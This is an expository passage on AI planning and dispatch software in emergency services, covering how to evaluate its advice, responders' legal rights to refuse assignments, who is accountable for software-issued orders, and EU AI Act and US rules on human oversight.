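Months of partial service in London had already exposed most of the individual faults. Staff knew that crews took vehicles other than those assigned, that messages failed and that positions were sometimes wrong. Allocators with paper records corrected these errors as they arose, so nobody saw how the faults would combine once the allocators could no longer correct them. The service had also begun its trial of vehicle tracking and status reports in the division whose crews it considered most supportive. The growing queue appeared only in full operation, with every crew and a normal day's calls, and a short trial with willing users would probably have missed it too.

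Service records are much weaker evidence of whether the software's advice helps. Suppose a service finds that ambulances arrive late on 10 percent of calls when dispatchers follow the software and on 20 percent when they overrule it. Overruling the software might cause the extra delays, or dispatchers might mostly overrule it when a road is flooded, in which case following it on those calls might have caused even more delays.

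The Swedish trial largely avoided this problem because nearly all the waiting patients eventually had their vital signs measured, so the researchers could score both the dispatcher's choice and the program's. A choice between two ambulances is harder to judge, since only one makes the journey. A service would have to show the recommendation on randomly chosen calls and hide it on the rest, then compare arrival times across all the calls in each group.

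Few researchers have run a trial like the Swedish one. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* found five studies of software that supports dispatch decisions. Three tested models on past records, one compared a language model's answers with those of experts, and only one, apparently the Swedish study, was a randomized trial.

A service that can't run a trial could have the program record its recommendations without displaying them, as the Swedish program sometimes did. This would show how often dispatchers already make the same choice, and so how much the software could change. Swedish dispatchers chose the recommended patient 54 percent of the time without seeing the recommendation and 80.9 percent of the time when they saw it. A service that measured only the second figure would have credited the software with at least twice as many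 decisions as it changed.

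## Rules on oversight, obedience and refusal

The consequences of refusing an instruction depend on the responder's profession and on whether a person with authority issued it. Dispatchers in the Swedish trial could ignore the program's advice without disobeying anyone, but a soldier who ignores an instruction may be committing a crime, and a firefighter who does so may be defying her supervisor.

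### Soldiers, firefighters and medics

The Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it a crime for American service members to disobey a lawful order. Courts-martial infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so anyone who refuses it does so at her own risk. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime, but danger alone does not make an order unlawful. If an officer orders a soldier to take a planner's bad route to the fuel at point 22, she can object, and under mission command she may be able to find another way there, but she has no general right to refuse the task because it is too risky.

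Most firefighters are civilians, many of them volunteers, so their services usually treat disobedience as a disciplinary matter. In the EU, Directive 89/391 protects workers from penalties if they leave their post because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. It exempts activities in the armed forces, police and civil protection that inevitably conflict with its rules. In a 2005 case about Hamburg's firefighters, the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption covers exceptional events such as major disasters, but not ordinary firefighting. The protection is therefore least certain in large disasters, which is also when an AI planner would be most useful.

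A commander can decide where a medic goes but has less say over whom she treats first. In armed conflict, the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not ratified, forbids anyone to compel medical personnel to act against medical ethics. Civilian medics follow clinical protocols and professional codes. A planner that only assigns locations can still interfere with a medic's duties by moving her away from a patient. In the earlier four-person example, the planner moved the medic from a human victim to an animal, which would have given her a professional reason to object.

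### Refusing an assignment on a wildland fire

American wildland firefighters have a written procedure for refusing risk. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *NWCG Incident Response Pocket Guide (IRPG)* (2025) sets it out for federal, state, tribal and local crews, though each agency decides whether to adopt it. Santa Clara County's *Local Fire Service and Rescue Mutual Aid Plan* (2020), for example, includes the same procedure.

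The guide calls a refusal a "turn down", which is when a firefighter decides she can't carry out an assignment as given and can't negotiate an alternative. She may turn it down as unsafe if it violates safe work practices, environmental conditions make it unsafe, she lacks the qualifications or experience, or the equipment is defective. She must also suggest safer ways to do the job, as far as she can.

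According to the guide, crew leaders should consider fatigue when they accept assignments, even though it is not on the list, and 24 hours without sleep affects decisions about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.10. A leader could argue that sending an exhausted crew violates safe work practices.

The firefighter tells her supervisor directly and documents her reasons using the guide's risk criteria. The supervisor immediately informs the safety officer or, if there is none, a section chief or the Incident Commander. A supervisor who then asks another crew to do the job must tell them that someone turned it down and why. If the hazard remains unresolved, the firefighter should also file a safety report. None of this stops the operation, and the second crew may accept the task.

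AtomicOrchid's reject button did not send a reason, so HQ had nothing to pass on to the next pair. A planner for real crews would need to give them a separate way to report danger, and the planner would have to hold the task until someone at HQ had passed on the reason.

Warning the second crew has a drawback. In the earlier example, one refusal raised the estimated chance that a building was unsafe from 10 to 47 percent. Suppose a crew that hasn't heard about the refusal turns down 80 percent of unsafe buildings and 10 percent of safe ones, as before, but a crew that has heard about it turns down 90 percent of unsafe buildings and 40 percent of safe ones.

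| After one refusal | Second crew not warned | Second crew warned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it enters an unsafe building | 9% | 5% |
| Chance that it leaves a safe building unsearched | 5% | 21% |
| Chance that the building is unsafe if it also refuses | 88% | 67% |

The warning nearly halves the danger to the second crew but leaves more safe buildings unsearched. It also makes a second refusal weaker evidence of danger, because the first refusal influenced it. A commander should therefore try to get an independent look at the building before treating two refusals as proof.

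The procedure contains no rule against punishing someone who uses it. Aircrews have had more explicit support. A safety alert from the Department of the Interior (2016) gave pilots the final authority to fly or not, and required staff to report any threat of reassignment, release or contract action over a refusal. Its later alert (2021) recognized refusals by aircrews and organizations as well as individuals. California Professional Firefighters' *When to Say No* says that no employer has the right to force a firefighter to take an unacceptable risk, but a union's guidance is not legally binding.

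### Whose order is it?

Software holds no rank, so its instructions have authority only when they come from a person. When an officer approves an assignment and the program delivers it, the assignment is the officer's order. Under American military law, an order can take any form and be sent by any means, as long as it is understandable. But to convict a soldier of wilfully disobeying a superior officer, a court-martial must find that she knew about the order and knew it came from her superior. If the order appeared as a pop-up that named only a partner and a target, it would be hard to prove that she knew who gave it.

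The duty to obey is less clear when the planner sends instructions that no officer has seen. A commander could order everyone in advance to follow the planner, so that ignoring an assignment would breach that order. It is doubtful whether the order would cover an assignment the commander would have rejected on sight, and the question appears untested in court. Fire crews face a more immediate problem if the planner and a supervisor give conflicting instructions. Unity of command favours the supervisor, unless the service has decided otherwise beforehand.

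Each message should therefore state whether it is advice or an order, who approved it, and when. If the planner changes an assignment, the new assignment needs its own approval. Under this rule, the five instructions that the AtomicOrchid player AW received in two minutes would have needed five approvals.

Braga and colleagues propose a related safeguard for Brazil's armed forces. Their software would process only instructions from an authenticated source within the chain of command, and it would log them all. Soldiers would need the same assurance about assignments from the software, especially if an enemy could send false ones. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, its best-known policy on human judgment and autonomy, does not address this problem because it concerns weapon systems, while a planner of this kind directs a force's own medics and engineers.

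If a crew obeys a bad instruction and somebody is hurt, responsibility may fall on the officer who approved the plan, the service that chose the software and trained the officer, and the developer if its product was defective. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Under the directive, an injured responder could claim compensation from the developer without proving negligence, but would still have to prove that a defect caused the injury.

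*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that it will matter how closely the overseer followed the system's instructions for use. This could be unfair to an officer who had one minute to review a plan. Following the instructions would protect her only if they gave her enough time and information to find an error in the plan.

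If a crew refuses an assignment and a casualty dies, a documented turn down helps the crew because it records the danger they reported and makes the supervisor responsible for deciding whether to send anyone else. If the crew only pressed a reject button, an investigator might find no record except the planner's high estimate of success.

### Emergency dispatch in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on uses it classifies as high-risk. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the list, which includes AI used "to dispatch, or to establish priority in the dispatching of, emergency first response services". The same item covers software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, and systems for emergency patient triage.

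Human approval does not remove a planner from this category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The Commission considers a wildfire system that clearly recommends how to allocate staff high-risk, even though it only supports human decisions. Both versions of AtomicOrchid's planner would fall into the category if a fire service used them, since both assign people to rescue tasks.

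Software that only informs responders may fall outside the high-risk category. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines in *Essential Services*, a tool that transcribes emergency calls without evaluating them is not high-risk. A display that shows a commander the casualties' locations and temperatures is exempt because it does not rank the casualties. A tool that interprets weather risks before a probable emergency to help position firefighters is also exempt, provided that analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. This last tool resembles the high-risk wildfire system, so a developer might be tempted to call its planner "preparatory". The guidelines limit this option by treating linked components as one system when together they influence the decision.

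A planner that tracks individual responders would be harder to exempt, because the Act denies exemptions to systems that profile people. Predicting each firefighter's fatigue or likelihood of refusal would probably count as profiling. The Act's employment rules also separately classify systems as high-risk if they allocate work according to individual behaviour or personal traits, so the features that would help a planner allow for human limits could bring it under those rules too.

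The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk requirements for dispatch software, including planners that dispatch crews, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which could include a triage tool that counts as a medical device.

Developers and users of software already in service have more time to comply, unless its design changes significantly. For software intended for public authorities, the deadline is 2 August 2030. A fire service that installed a planner in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could therefore use it for almost three years before the requirements applied.

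### Headquarters' override and the crew's refusal

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which covers human oversight under the Act, requires developers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Developers can easily tell officers about automation bias, but the experiments on trust give little reason to think that awareness alone would make officers catch errors.

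The Act generally requires two competent people to verify a remote biometric match, such as a face recognized from a distance, before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for dispatch, so one officer could approve an assignment that sends a crew into a fire.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires services that use the software to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a service has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities. Responders repeatedly turning down similar assignments could be such a reason, but only if the service collects these refusals and someone looks for a pattern.

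All these powers belong to the overseers the service appoints, normally officers at HQ. The oversight rules give the crew no right to refuse. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system, but it does not need their consent. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still allows national laws and collective agreements to give workers more protection. A firefighters' union could therefore negotiate a refusal procedure like the American one, with a ban on retaliation.

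The Act's logging rule also favours HQ's view of events. Services must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. These logs might record that a pair rejected a task, but they would not capture a warning that the pair gave over the radio. To reconstruct a refusal, an investigator would need:

- the plan and the age of the data behind it
- the name of the person who approved it and the time of approval
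- confirmation that the crew received it
- the crew's reason for refusing
- confirmation that the next crew heard that reason

The dispatch log in *FireOPS* did not include even the acknowledgements. To learn from refusals, a service would have to link its radio and safety records to the planner's log. It may need to keep them for more than six months if an inquest starts late.

### Military use and disaster relief

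The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. An army can therefore use a planner to direct its own soldiers in combat without meeting the Act's oversight rules, though military law still applies.

Under Recital 24 of the Act, the military exclusion stops covering a system if someone uses it, even temporarily, for civilian or humanitarian purposes. An army that used its battlefield planner to send soldiers and civilian medics to flood victims would probably have to comply with the Act for that operation, so it would need to train overseers before a flood.

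A planner sold to both an army and a fire service would also need to meet the high-risk rules, if regulators follow the draft guidelines' reasoning about software shared by police and intelligence agencies. The fire service would have duties as a user, but the army would have none for its purely military operations. Verfassungsblog warns that the boundary between national security and public security is hard to draw in practice, so a joint response to a terrorist attack could be hard to classify.

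### American rules and fire-service guidance

Federal rules in the United States depend on which agency uses the AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB), requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* quotes the memo's definition, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect human health and safety or public safety. A planner that assigned federal wildfire crews would almost certainly qualify.

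The National Law Review lists the main safeguards. Agencies must test the system before using it, assess its impact, train people to oversee it and give them ways to intervene. They must offer remedies or appeals to people affected by its decisions, and stop or pause a system that does not comply. An appeal may help someone denied a benefit, but it comes too late for a firefighter deciding whether to enter a building. As in the EU, a crew's immediate protection has to come from the service's own refusal procedure.

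The memo governs federal agencies, so it does not bind a city fire department that buys its own planner. FireRescue1's *AI risk management* (2026) recommends that departments use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A department applying the framework to a planner could name the officers who may approve assignments, identify the crews and incidents the planner affects, measure its errors and refusals, and set conditions for switching it off. The framework would not require a department to protect a crew that refuses an assignment.

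In FireRescue1's *AI is an assistant, not an automator* (2026), speaker Dan Chuparkoff urges fire service leaders to use AI for routine work and leave judgment and accountability to humans. This advice does not settle whether assigning two responders to a target is routine. It may be routine when both are rested and the route is safe, but if the wind changes, the same assignment can put their lives at risk.

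### When the link to headquarters fails

HQ cannot override an instruction if it can't reach the crew. The AI Act's stop function would halt the planner, but a pair already walking towards the cloud might never learn that it had stopped. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, but doesn't specify what people in the field should do.

Under the National Wildfire Coordinating Group's guide, crews need backup communication procedures, check-in times and more than one escape route before they start work, with travel times that allow for fatigue and the slowest person. Leaders must explain the purpose of each task, act when they have no orders, and improvise within their own leader's intent. A crew given only a target number and a partner's name cannot improvise well within that intent.

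Check-ins alone may be too slow. If a crew reports every 15 minutes and its link fails at a random moment, HQ will notice after 7.5 minutes on average. According to the guide, a fire can become deadly in as little as five minutes. The crew therefore needs to know in advance when to abandon the task. An instruction could read: "Move the fuel at point 22 to zone 6 before the cloud reaches it. Leave by 14:20, with or without the fuel."

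The planner needs a matching rule so that it does not treat silence as a refusal or a completed task. Suppose two pairs have agreed to meet at a damaged bridge and one loses contact. If the planner immediately sends the other pair elsewhere, the silent pair may wait at the bridge for help that isn't coming. The planner should keep the joint assignment in place until its deadline unless the pair still in contact is in danger. After the deadline, HQ can expect the silent pair to be on its way to the safe zone and knows where to start looking if they don't arrive.
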